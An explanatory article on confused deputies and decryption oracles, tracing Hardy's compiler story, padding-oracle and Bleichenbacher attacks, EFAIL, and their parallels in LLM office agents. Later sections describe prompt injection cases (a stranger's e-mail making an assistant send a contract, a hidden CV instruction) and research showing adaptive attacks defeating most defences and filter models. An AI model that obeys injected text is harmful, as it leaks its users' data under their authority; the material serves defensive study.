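# Language models as confused deputies and decryption oracles

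## What are a confused deputy and a decryption oracle?

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a party that lacks that authority. A decryption oracle is a component that holds a decryption key and reveals some or all of what a submitted ciphertext (an encrypted text) contains. Both terms come from computer security and are older than the language models behind today's AI assistants. The first goes back to a 1988 paper about a compiler, and the second to the theory of encryption. They have become relevant again because companies now place language models between people and private data, with permission to read mail, open files and send messages. In 2026, the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on such systems that included a "confused deputy" scenario, TechInformed reported.

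### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy*, by the operating system designer Norm Hardy, tells a story that he called "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details. Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold shared use of its computers, offered a Fortran compiler, which translates source code into a form that the machine can run. The compiler was in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output to that file.

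Tymshare wanted to know which features of the language its customers used, so its engineers changed the compiler to record usage statistics in a file named STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler needed its own permission to write to that file, regardless of who ran it. The engineers gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

SYSX also held a file named BILL, which contained Tymshare's billing information. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

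Hardy could find no file name check that would fix the compiler. The compiler could not refuse every name outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse names in SYSX either, because the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the output code, and people with legitimate access to SYSX might want their output there. Banning only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

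Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. To notice the problem, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change was unclear. Meanwhile, Tymshare's rules for opening files were growing more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission opened security holes in existing programs, while added restrictions broke programs that had worked.

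His diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". These masters are now called principals, meaning the people, organisations or programs on whose behalf a program acts. The customer who ran the compiler lent it permission to write that customer's files, and Tymshare's licence added permission to write in SYSX. The programmers meant the compiler to use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the debugging output. But the compiler could not specify which permission it was using when it asked to open a file, so the operating system granted any request that either permission allowed.

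### Ambient authority and capabilities

A program has ambient authority when its permissions apply to everything it does, without the program saying which one it is using. The term is central to Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished*, which compares ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone who qualifies. File permissions work this way in Unix, an operating system that Hardy likened to Tymshare's. A program asks for a file by name and presents no credential. Miller and colleagues stress that the access the compiler used was legitimate. The compiler used it for the wrong purpose, and a program that cannot tell its permissions apart cannot tie each one to a purpose.

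Tymshare first added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler had then tried to open BILL under the customer's authority, the system would have correctly refused. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities. The system also had permissions that did not concern files, and Hardy's team saw no obvious way to extend the new call to them.

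Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. The engineers give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a customer who wants debugging output supplies a second capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, without handling any file names. A customer who may not write to BILL cannot supply a capability for it, so the compiler cannot overwrite BILL on that customer's behalf.

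A single object now determines both which file the compiler should write and whether it may write it. Tymshare's system determined these separately. A file name is only text, and anyone who learns it can type it. Miller and colleagues trace the common form of the problem to this separation of name and permission, in which one party supplies the name, another has supplied the permission, and the deputy combines them.

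File descriptors in ordinary Unix, which are handles to open files, are close to capabilities. A program cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a descriptor. A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, retells the story with file descriptors. In their version, a small launcher program with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the customer names the billing file, the launcher lacks permission to open it, so the compiler receives no descriptor for it. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities, except that an ordinary access list still controls the channel through which one process passes a descriptor to another.

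Miller and colleagues point out that a badly written program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds until one works, because it has discarded the link between each capability and its purpose. Before they built capability systems, Hardy and his colleagues also feared that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage. He reported that in practice capabilities replaced so many older mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists. Hardy was not a neutral judge, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. He also acknowledged that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than of the advantages.

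### A definition in four conditions

The compiler story is vivid but tied to files and directories. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a definition that fits any system. Let a privilege be a pair (*o*, *r*), where *o* is an operation such as reading or writing and *r* is a resource. Let Priv(*p*) be the set of privileges that a principal *p* holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

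1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends a request to *D*.
4. As a consequence of the request, *D* exercises (*o*, *r*).

At Tymshare the privilege was (write, BILL), and all four conditions held. Taken literally, though, the conditions also cover behavior that is intended. They hold for (write, STAT), for example: the customer is not allowed to write to the statistics file, the compiler is, the customer asks for a compilation, and the compiler writes to STAT as a result. Tymshare intended the compiler to do this. Similarly, a payment service meets the conditions when it works as intended and moves money through a banking system that its customers cannot operate themselves.

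Gallo therefore adds two tests to the definition. A deputy is confused only if the request picked out the target and the requester had no right to bring the action about, even through someone else. No customer chose STAT, so writing to it is the compiler's own housekeeping. The payment customer was entitled to cause the payment, so the service acts under a legitimate delegation. The customer who named BILL chose the target and had no right to cause a write to it, so the compiler is a confused deputy. Whoever builds the system needs more than an ordinary list of file permissions, which records what each user may do directly but not what each user may cause. Someone must also determine which of a deputy's actions a request has caused, a problem Gallo leaves to future work.

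### Oracles and decryption oracles

In security, an oracle is a component that answers queries about data the asker cannot read, either in full or with just a yes or no. For example, a website's sign-up form is an oracle if it reports that an e-mail address already has an account, because it lets a visitor who cannot open the site's customer list check whether a particular person is on it.

*Formal Models for Cryptography*, a university course handout, describes a cryptographic oracle as a tamper-proof device. An outsider can give it inputs and read its outputs, but can't see or control the key inside. If the device decrypts those inputs, it is a decryption oracle, and the outsider can read encrypted messages without learning the key. When cryptographers evaluate an encryption method, they routinely assume that the attacker has access to a decryption oracle, reasoning that any method able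 to withstand this attacker will also withstand weaker ones. A padding oracle reveals only whether the decrypted text is correctly formatted, but Rosulek (2017), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, explains why even that can be enough to expose a whole message.

A person can also act as a decryption oracle. *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (Müller, Brinkmann et al., 2019) describes a long-known weakness of encrypted e-mail. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Eve, who runs a mail server along the way, keeps a copy that she cannot read. Eve sends the copy to Bob under her own name, and his mail program decrypts it with his key. If Bob replies and his program quotes the message, as mail programs commonly do, Eve can read what Alice wrote.

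Experts had generally accepted this risk because they assumed Bob would notice a letter from Eve that ended with Alice's signature. Müller and colleagues showed that this assumption was unsafe, since e-mail formatting could hide the old text from Bob. At least one of their attacks worked on 17 of the 19 mail programs they tested that supported the OpenPGP encryption standard, and on 21 of the 22 that supported its rival, S/MIME. These counts include attacks on digital signatures. The attacks did not break the encryption itself. The researchers reported the flaws to the affected vendors and proposed countermeasures.

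### What the two have in common

*Additional authenticated data*, a page of Google Cloud's technical documentation, describes a hypothetical diary application that is both a confused deputy and a decryption oracle. The application encrypts every entry and holds the key for all its users. Alice writes an entry, and the application stores the ciphertext in her part of the storage. Another user, Mallory, manages to copy that ciphertext into her own part and asks to see the entry. The application finds it among Mallory's entries, decrypts it and shows her what Alice wrote.

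Gallo's conditions apply here. Mallory lacks the privilege of decrypting Alice's diary, the application has it, Mallory sends a request, and the application decrypts the diary as a result. The application is therefore a confused deputy, and because its authority is a key, it is also a decryption oracle. Confused deputies and decryption oracles both use a permission or a key for whoever asks, treating the request itself as sufficient evidence that the asker is entitled to the result. The harm can differ, since Tymshare's compiler destroyed records without revealing anything to the customer, whereas an oracle reveals the data and leaves it intact.

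The repair is to tie each ciphertext to its proper reader, much as Hardy's repair used capabilities to tie a resource to a permission. Google's encryption service lets the application attach a string, such as the user's name, when it encrypts an entry, and will decrypt the entry only if the application presents the same string again. If Mallory submits Alice's ciphertext, the application presents Mallory's name and the decryption fails. This is context binding, which means tying a ciphertext or token to the user, session and recipient it was made for, so that it fails elsewhere. The string does not make the encryption stronger, and the protection fails if Mallory can trick the application into presenting Alice's name for her.

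### An office assistant as deputy and oracle

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read mail and open shared files. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model works from its context window, which is all the text it can refer to while it generates a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes this as the model's "working memory". For the assistant, it includes the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, and any mail or document the assistant has opened.

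On its own a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when its developers connect it to tools through which it can read data and act. The link between text and action is the tool call, a structured request by the model that the surrounding software run a function with given values, for instance "search the inbox for invoices from March". The software runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model produces its next step. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this step as

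*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

The model *f* samples its next action *a*ₜ based on the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr*ₜ₋₁ of earlier actions and their results, and a stored memory *M*ₜ. When the assistant opens a message from a stranger, the text of the message becomes part of that record and influences what the assistant does from then on, just as the employee's request does.

That makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. For example, an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message from outside the company contains a sentence asking for a confidential contract. If the model acts on that sentence, it issues a tool call, and the mail software sends the contract under the employee's account. The stranger had no right to the contract, but the assistant had access to it and sent it because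 of the stranger's message. The employee's account corresponds to the home files licence, since its permissions cover every tool call, whichever text prompted it.

The assistant can be an oracle in the same position, because it answers questions and reads files and mail that other people cannot. If a colleague without access to the personnel files asks whether a certain name appears in them, the colleague learns something about their contents from a plain yes, much as the visitor does from the sign-up form.

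Some instructions found inside documents are legitimate, and Siu and colleagues criticise definitions that treat them all as attacks. If the employee asks the assistant to work through a to-do list saved in a file, the instructions in the file are the employee's own and the assistant should follow them. The same request to delete a file may be routine housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who made it and for what task. Similarly, the file name BILL at Tymshare did not show whether the person who typed it had any right to the file.

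An agent is a harder case than a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences. First, fixed rules decided whether Tymshare's compiler could open a file, while an agent's decisions depend on the wording of its prompt and partly on chance. Second, the compiler drew its authority from two sources on one machine, but an agent's authority may pass through a chain of people, operators, subordinate agents and outside services. Third, Tymshare's customer had to run the compiler and type in a file name, whereas an attacker can put a request to an agent inside a document, an e-mail or a tool result. The stranger in the office example needs only the employee's e-mail address, not an account with the assistant. Hardy could also point to the line of code where the compiler should have declared whose authority it was using, but a language model has no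 such line. This is part of why David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model "inherently confusable".

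## How did yes-or-no answers defeat sound encryption?

In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), Serge Vaudenay showed how to use a padding oracle to read messages encrypted by a method that many internet standards then used. The attacker needs a copy of the ciphertext and a server that holds the key and tries to decrypt whatever it receives, but does not need the key or a weakness in the cipher.

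### Block chaining and padding

A block cipher encrypts data in blocks of a fixed size, which is 16 bytes in the widely used cipher AES. For longer messages, the standards Vaudenay examined used cipher block chaining, or CBC, which mixes each block of text with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. The mixing operation is exclusive or, written ⊕. It compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so mixing in the same byte twice restores the original. If *x*ᵢ is a block of text, *y*ᵢ is its ciphertext and *E* is encryption under the secret key, then

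*y*ᵢ = *E*(*x*ᵢ ⊕ *y*ᵢ₋₁)

The receiver reverses *E* with the matching decryption operation *D* and recovers the text:

*x*ᵢ = *D*(*y*ᵢ) ⊕ *y*ᵢ₋₁

Messages seldom fill their last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. In the scheme Vaudenay studied, every padding byte is set to the number of padding bytes. A message one byte short ends in 1, a message two bytes short ends in 2 2, and so on. After decryption, the receiver checks that the padding follows this rule and removes it. If the padding breaks the rule, the receiver usually returns an error.

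The weakness is in the second equation. An attacker can change the block *y*ᵢ₋₁ as it crosses the network, and each bit flipped there flips the same bit of the decrypted text *x*ᵢ. The attacker can therefore change the text predictably without knowing what it is.

### Why one bit per reply is enough

Suppose an attacker has captured a message and wants to know the last byte of one block. Let *d* be the last byte of *D*(*y*), where *y* is the ciphertext of that block. The attacker doesn't know *d*, but it is the same every time the server decrypts *y*. The attacker sends *y* again, this time after a made-up block whose last byte is *r*. The server's decrypted text now ends in *d* ⊕ *r*. For most values of *r* the padding is wrong and the server reports an error. For one value in 256, *d* ⊕ *r* equals 1, which is correct padding, and no error comes back. The attacker then knows that *d* = *r*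 ⊕ 1. (Sometimes a longer padding matches by accident, which a few more queries can rule out.)

For example, if the server accepts *r* = 75, then *d* is 74. If the preceding ciphertext block in the original message ended in 3, the original text ended in 74 ⊕ 3 = 73, the ASCII code for a capital I.

Finding the right value takes 128 attempts on average. Once the attacker knows the last byte, they can find the byte before it in the same way, and so on through the block. Vaudenay put the total at 1,024 queries for an 8-byte block. *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) gives a general figure of about 128*b* queries for a block of *b* bytes, or about 2,048 for a 16-byte block. Without the server, an attacker facing a 128-bit key would have 2¹²⁸ possible keys to search, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

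Because the server confirms each byte separately, an attacker can recover sixteen unknown bytes in at most about 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Guessing all sixteen at once could take up to 256¹⁶, or 2¹²⁸, guesses.

Changing the padding rule does not always stop the leak. Black and Urtubia examined eight rules and found that six leaked information through a padding oracle. One of the six, which many standards recommended, adds a single 1 bit and then zeros. Almost any block satisfies that rule, so the attacker can no longer work byte by byte and can only test a guess at a whole block. This still helps an attacker who has a short list of candidates, such as the standard greetings and addresses used in letters.

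### Where the attack worked

A system's exposure depended on how it responded to errors. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, closed the connection when the padding was wrong, so an attacker could make only one wrong guess per session. WTLS, a variant for mobile phones, sent its warnings unencrypted and seldom ended the session, because setting up a new one took a lot of a phone's resources. Vaudenay considered WTLS a perfect implementation of his oracle. Canvel and colleagues later extended the attack and extracted e-mail passwords from one implementation of SSL, the predecessor of TLS, according to Yau, Paterson and Mitchell's *Padding Oracle Attacks on CBC-mode Encryption with Secret and Random IVs*.

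TLS already had a defence against altered messages, called a message authentication code. The sender computes this short value from the message with a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it to check that nothing has changed. But TLS added the padding after computing the code, so the receiver had to check and remove the padding before it could check the code. Because the padding error came first, the code did not prevent the attack.

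Vaudenay also showed that several plausible repairs failed. Encrypting the message two or three times in CBC mode left it open to a similar attack. Another proposed repair was to keep secret the random block that starts the chain, but Yau and colleagues found attacks that still worked. In one of their examples, about 900 queries recovered 56 of the 64 bits in a block. Vaudenay concluded that a standard can be insecure even if it uses "unbroken cryptographic primitives", and that analysts must examine the cipher together with its surroundings.

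### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA

Four years earlier, an attack on RSA, a different kind of encryption, had used the same idea. RSA is a public-key method, so anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In SSL 3.0, a browser could choose a random secret and send it to the server encrypted with the server's public RSA key. Both sides then derived their session keys from that secret. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed how to recover such a secret from the server's error messages.

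RSA treats a message as a number *m* and encrypts it as *c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*, where *e* and *n* are public. If an attacker multiplies *c* by *s*ᵉ, the result decrypts to *ms* mod *n*. The attacker can therefore multiply the hidden message by any chosen number *s* without knowing the message. The standard required a decrypted message to begin with the bytes 0 and 2. If the server accepts the altered ciphertext, the attacker learns that

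2*B* ≤ *ms* mod *n* < 3*B*

where *B* = 2⁸⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ and *k* is the length of *n* in bytes. Each acceptance rules out more values of *m*, until only one is left. Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. His tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million.

Cryptographers had often dismissed such attacks as theoretical, because they seemed to require a device that returned complete decryptions. Bleichenbacher needed only an ordinary SSL server. The handshake ended with a test that an attacker could not pass without the secret, but the server revealed whether the format was right before reaching that test. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher and found that only one performed all the checks without leaking the result. Another performed them all but sent different alerts for different failures,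 which was enough for the attack.

### Timing

An obvious response was to make the error messages identical, but Bleichenbacher had already described how this could fail. Suppose a server rejects badly formatted messages at once, but checks the digital signature on correctly formatted ones before rejecting them. Both rejections may look the same, but the second takes longer, so an attacker who times them can tell them apart. The delay is a side channel, an observable by-product of a computation on secret data.

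In *Plaintext-Recovery Attacks Against Datagram TLS*, AlFardan and Paterson used small timing differences of this kind to recover full text from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They attacked its implementation of Datagram TLS, a variant of the protocol. In 2013 they extended the work to ordinary TLS with an attack they named Lucky Thirteen. The TLS standards by then included advice on avoiding padding oracles, but even software that followed it processed certain messages with correct padding slightly faster. The difference was a few hundred processor clock cycles, well under a millionth of a second, and AlFardan and Paterson detected it by timing when error messages arrived.

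Network delays obscured the small signal, so an attacker on the same local network needed about 8 million (2²³) sessions to recover one block. The researchers judged that the attack in that form posed no significant danger to ordinary users. Adding random delays to the server did not prevent the attack, because an attacker could average them out with more measurements. OpenSSL, GnuTLS and several other software projects released patches in early 2013.

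Paterson and two other colleagues had proved in 2011 that this part of TLS met a strong definition of security. The proof assumed that an attacker could not tell why a decryption had failed. Lucky Thirteen showed that real software did not satisfy this assumption, although the proof itself remained valid.

RSA has had the same trouble for longer. *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) notes that TLS 1.3 removed the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher attacked. But some servers still offer TLS 1.2 for older clients, and other protocols also use the old padding. García Escartín's *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (2026) says that exploitable oracles "still periodically appear". OpenSSL patched a Bleichenbacher-style flaw in June 2026, and vuln.today's *CVE-2026-42768* (2026) reported no known exploitation of it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42768* (2026), from Spain's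 national cybersecurity institute, says the flaw lets an attacker use the victim's application to decrypt or sign messages with the victim's private key. That makes the application a confused deputy as well as a decryption oracle. In August, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-16458* (2026) listed a timing flaw in ocrypto, another encryption library, which its maker fixed in version 4.0.1. Kario's draft *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification* (2026) would formally deprecate the old padding for encryption.

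### EFAIL

Padding oracles take thousands or millions of queries to reveal text, so they are poorly suited to encrypted e-mail, because few people would open thousands of strange messages. *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) presented attacks that could reveal a whole message using only one e-mail. The attacker starts as Eve did, with a copy of an encrypted e-mail, but does not need Bob to reply. Some affected programs sent out the decrypted text as soon as the recipient opened the message.

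The simpler attack exploited the way mail programs display messages. An e-mail can have several parts, some encrypted and some not. The vulnerable programs decrypted the encrypted part correctly and then combined all the parts into a single web page. An attacker could place unencrypted parts around the old ciphertext so that the decrypted text became a piece of a remote image's address. When the program requested the image, it sent that address, including the decrypted text, to the attacker's server. Poddebniak and colleagues called the result "trivial decryption oracles". Five programs were directly vulnerable. Apple's mail programs for computers and phones loaded remote images without asking the user, while the other three, including Thunderbird, required some user action.

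A second attack altered the ciphertext. It relied on the weakness of CBC that Vaudenay had used, and on a similar one in the mode that OpenPGP uses. An attacker who knows one block of the plaintext can change it into text they choose, and the standard header lines in e-mails supply such a block. The attacker could thus insert the request for outside content into the encrypted message. Poddebniak and colleagues found ways to leak the decrypted text from 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs they tested. Their website, EFAIL, gives 25 for S/MIME.

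OpenPGP had a check for altered messages, but when it failed, some programs only warned the user and displayed the text anyway. The warning was useless by then, because displaying the text sent it out.

Several vendors had released fixes by May 2018, but other researchers later published ways around the fixes for Thunderbird and Apple Mail. EFAIL also reports changes to the drafts of both standards. The S/MIME draft recommended authenticated encryption and warned that programs should treat the parts of a mixed message as coming from different sources. The OpenPGP draft deprecated the format that had no protection against alteration.

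### What each repair stops

Giving every failure the same response stops an attacker who reads error messages. The software must also take the same amount of time to handle every failure to stop an attacker who measures response times, and Lucky Thirteen showed that this is difficult. Neither measure stops EFAIL, which leaks the decrypted text after decryption succeeds.

Authenticated encryption prevents an attacker from asking useful questions. It adds a tag that only a key holder can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match. Since the attacker cannot produce a valid tag for an altered ciphertext, the receiver rejects every alteration in the same way, whatever the text contains. Vaudenay at first considered this "an overkill" and thought that a simple checksum inside the encrypted message might be enough. He changed his mind after the cryptographer David Wagner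 found a way to use such a checksum to confirm guesses about the text. Black and Urtubia also argued that authentication is necessary even when only secrecy matters, because new oracles will keep appearing as long as attackers can alter ciphertexts freely.

The receiver must verify the tag before it looks at the padding or does anything else with the text. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) says that TLS "famously did it the wrong way round". The current version, TLS 1.3, allows only authenticated encryption.

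Software can still undo the protection if the message itself determines how the receiver checks it. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed such a flaw in its handling of a message format that S/MIME also uses. Each message specifies its own cipher, and OpenSSL did not require an authenticated one. An attacker could alter a properly protected message so that the recipient's software decrypted the altered text under the same key without checking any tag. If the application then showed in any way whether decryption had succeeded, it became an oracle. OpenSSL fixed the flaw in versions 4.0.1, 3.6.3, 3.5.7, 3.4.6 and 3.0.21.

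Poddebniak and colleagues had warned of this kind of downgrade in 2018 and proposed a form of context binding to prevent it. The software would use the message key *k* only to derive a separate key for each cipher, such as KDF(*k*, "AES-CBC") and KDF(*k*, "AES-GCM"), where KDF is a function that makes a new key from a key and a label. A message encrypted for one cipher would then decrypt to nonsense under another. Binding a ciphertext to its owner, as in the diary application, works on the same principle. It stops an attacker who copies the ciphertext unchanged, which authenticated encryption alone cannot do because the copy still has a valid tag.

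For the same reason, authenticated encryption could not stop the simpler EFAIL attack, which also left the ciphertext unaltered. Stopping that attack required limits on what a mail program does after decryption. The program can keep decrypted text apart from content from other sources, much as a browser keeps one website from reading another's data. It can refuse to load remote content, although mail programs have many ways to contact outside servers, and the researchers got around the blocking in 22 programs. It can also withhold all text until it has verified the authentication tag, because some authenticated schemes let a program release text piece by piece and report an error only at the end, when the text may already have leaked.

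These limits are harder to apply when one system decrypts a message and another displays it. Many companies use a gateway that decrypts incoming mail and forwards it as ordinary text, so the employee's mail program cannot distinguish the parts that were encrypted. Of the 48 mail programs that Poddebniak and colleagues tested, 17 would have leaked text behind a gateway that replaced the encrypted part with its decrypted contents. The researchers suggested that the gateway display only the first part of a message and turn the other parts into attachments.

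### Three conditions

The attacks on servers and on mail programs depended on the same three conditions:

1. The component holds a key.
2. It accepts input from an outsider.
3. It responds in a way that depends on the plaintext.

A component can serve as a decryption oracle only if it holds the key, decrypts ciphertexts that an attacker submits, and responds in an observable way that depends on the plaintext. Web servers and mail programs can't easily avoid the first two conditions, because they need their keys and must accept messages from strangers. Authenticated encryption and context binding therefore narrow the second condition by restricting which ciphertexts the component will decrypt and where. Identical responses and limits on what the component does after decryption address the third condition, which is the easiest to overlook because a response can be an error message, a delay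 or a request for an image. Because the conditions are not specific to padding or e-mail, they apply equally to a language-model service that accepts encrypted reasoning blocks, which are ciphertexts of a model's hidden reasoning that customers send back with later requests.

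## Why can a language model not keep its callers apart?

An office assistant's standing instructions, its user's request and a stranger's e-mail all reach the language model as one continuous text. In December 2025, David C based the National Cyber Security Centre's argument on this fact. Many security engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that is now rare on websites. David C called the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way.

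### Commands and data in a single text

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. If its program pastes whatever the visitor types into the command, a visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change what the database does. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the typed text separately. The database then treats the text as a surname whatever it contains, so the programmer doesn't need to recognise malicious input.

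A model has no such separation. The surrounding software joins everything into one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), *q* followed by *v*, and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score a candidate's CV. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but a candidate can hide an instruction in it to approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction just as it follows the recruiter's.

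Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make confusion less likely and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. A designer should assume that a successful injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

This argument shows that nothing in a model's design rules out confusion between callers, but not how often that confusion happens. A model without a built-in boundary might still learn to respect one nearly all the time.

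The fix used for databases would also be too strict for many of an assistant's tasks, because some instructions in documents are legitimate. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The agent should follow the recipe's instruction about oven temperature, even though it comes from a stranger.

### Two failures with one name

Security writers use "confused deputy" for two failures that need different repairs. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for a known user who asks for something that user may not have. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, the failure occurs when the agent opens the database although

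(user, database) ∉ *R* and (agent, database) ∈ *R*

This is close to what happened at Tymshare, where a customer with a valid account gave the name of a file they could not write to.

David C applies the term to prompt injection, where an outsider's text redirects a legitimate request, as when the office assistant sent a stranger the contract. The employee's account had access to the contract, so a check of the employee's permissions would have found nothing wrong.

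Siu and colleagues define this second failure by asking where an instruction came from and whether the action served the user's task. Let *o*₀ be the objective in the user's prompt and *a*ₜ the agent's action. An idealised function *I* picks out the inputs that acted as instructions for *a*ₜ, and another function, *L*, gives the sources of each input. Let *A* be the set of sources that the system has authenticated, such as a logged-in user. Finally, *H* is 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it does not. An indirect prompt injection, meaning one that arrives through outside content, has occurred if

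*s* ∉ *A* for some source *s* of those instructions, and *H*(*a*ₜ, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *o*₀) = 0

where *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier steps. The oven temperature comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the task, so following it is no injection. Sending the contract to the stranger meets both conditions.

This definition misses one of the paper's own examples. A user tells a cooking agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards to charge. Siu and colleagues consider this a violation, since only the user should choose the card. But paying by card serves the order, so *H* is 1 and the formula does not count the case as an injection. The action would also pass their overall security test unless the system's permissions barred that card. The recipe page named the resource and the deputy supplied the permission, as when Tymshare's customer named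 BILL. Attacks that stay within the user's task are therefore hard even to define.

The conventional remedy for the salary request is to check the permissions of the person asking. Preventing the injected e-mail from working requires knowing which text caused an action, which is what *I* specifies. Siu and colleagues use *I* and *L* to describe the information a perfect defence would need. Real defences have to estimate that information from the behavior of a neural network.

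### Why Hardy's repairs do not carry over

Tymshare's compiler used separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so its structure provided what *I* is meant to provide. A language model, by contrast, uses the same calculation to produce every tool call.

Tymshare's first repair was a system call with which a program declared whose authority it was using. A model could make such a declaration, but it would produce it from the same context window as the action, so an e-mail that can change the action can change the declaration too. Capabilities have a similar limit. An agent that holds one capability for reading a contract and another for sending mail can still combine them at a stranger's suggestion. Capabilities do restrict what the agent can reach, and some newer designs also take the choice away from the model.

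An agent also has more principals than the compiler's two, and their standing can change while it works. Siu and colleagues therefore define the set of authenticated sources separately for each step. A user who logs out is no longer in the set, but that user's words may remain in the agent's memory. In one of their examples, an agent stores one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another user. This happens without any injection, because the agent does not record whose information it is.

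An agent's decisions are partly random, so the same e-mail attack may fail once and succeed the next time, which makes repairs harder to verify. Testing gives a success rate only for the attacks that someone tried, and evaluators have to judge a defence by such rates.

### The case that confusion can become rare

Developers have two main ways to make injection succeed less often without changing how a model processes text. They can train the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. They can also mark outside text, for example with labels, to indicate where it came from. David C describes both methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, but accepts that they help and cites Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder.

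The best argument for relying on these methods is that companies already accept a similar risk from people. A human assistant also receives instructions and data through the same channel, and a forged letter can fool them, yet companies don't demand proof that this will never happen. If a model is fooled less often than a careful employee, the lack of a guarantee may matter little for ordinary work.

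Some developers believe they are making fast progress. In July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this was more exciting than any of the model's other test scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). A year earlier, Willison (2025) had quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Both statements can be true, since a model can be the most resistant so far and still not be secure.

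### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can score well merely because the test was easy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested the defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or against automated methods that took no account of it.

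Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers. Their automated attacks repeatedly tried a text and revised it based on the system's response. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Marking did not reliably stop attacks. The researchers tested one method that labels text by its source and another that repeats the user's request after the outside text. The success rate of a standard set of attacks on simulated office agents was as low as 1%, but adaptive search raised it above 95% for both methods. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on the first method and 178 on the second.

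Training models to resist injection worked no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that attacks on their trained model succeeded 2% of the time on the same set, but adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Another trained defence, StruQ, failed in every case the researchers tried. Many attacks succeeded because the model could not distinguish the developer's real instructions from an imitation of them, the weakness one would expect from David C's argument.

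Four of the defences were filters, separate models that scan text for attacks. Adaptive search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. A filter is itself a model that an attacker can fool. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so blocking them would have meant blocking a lot of ordinary text too. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

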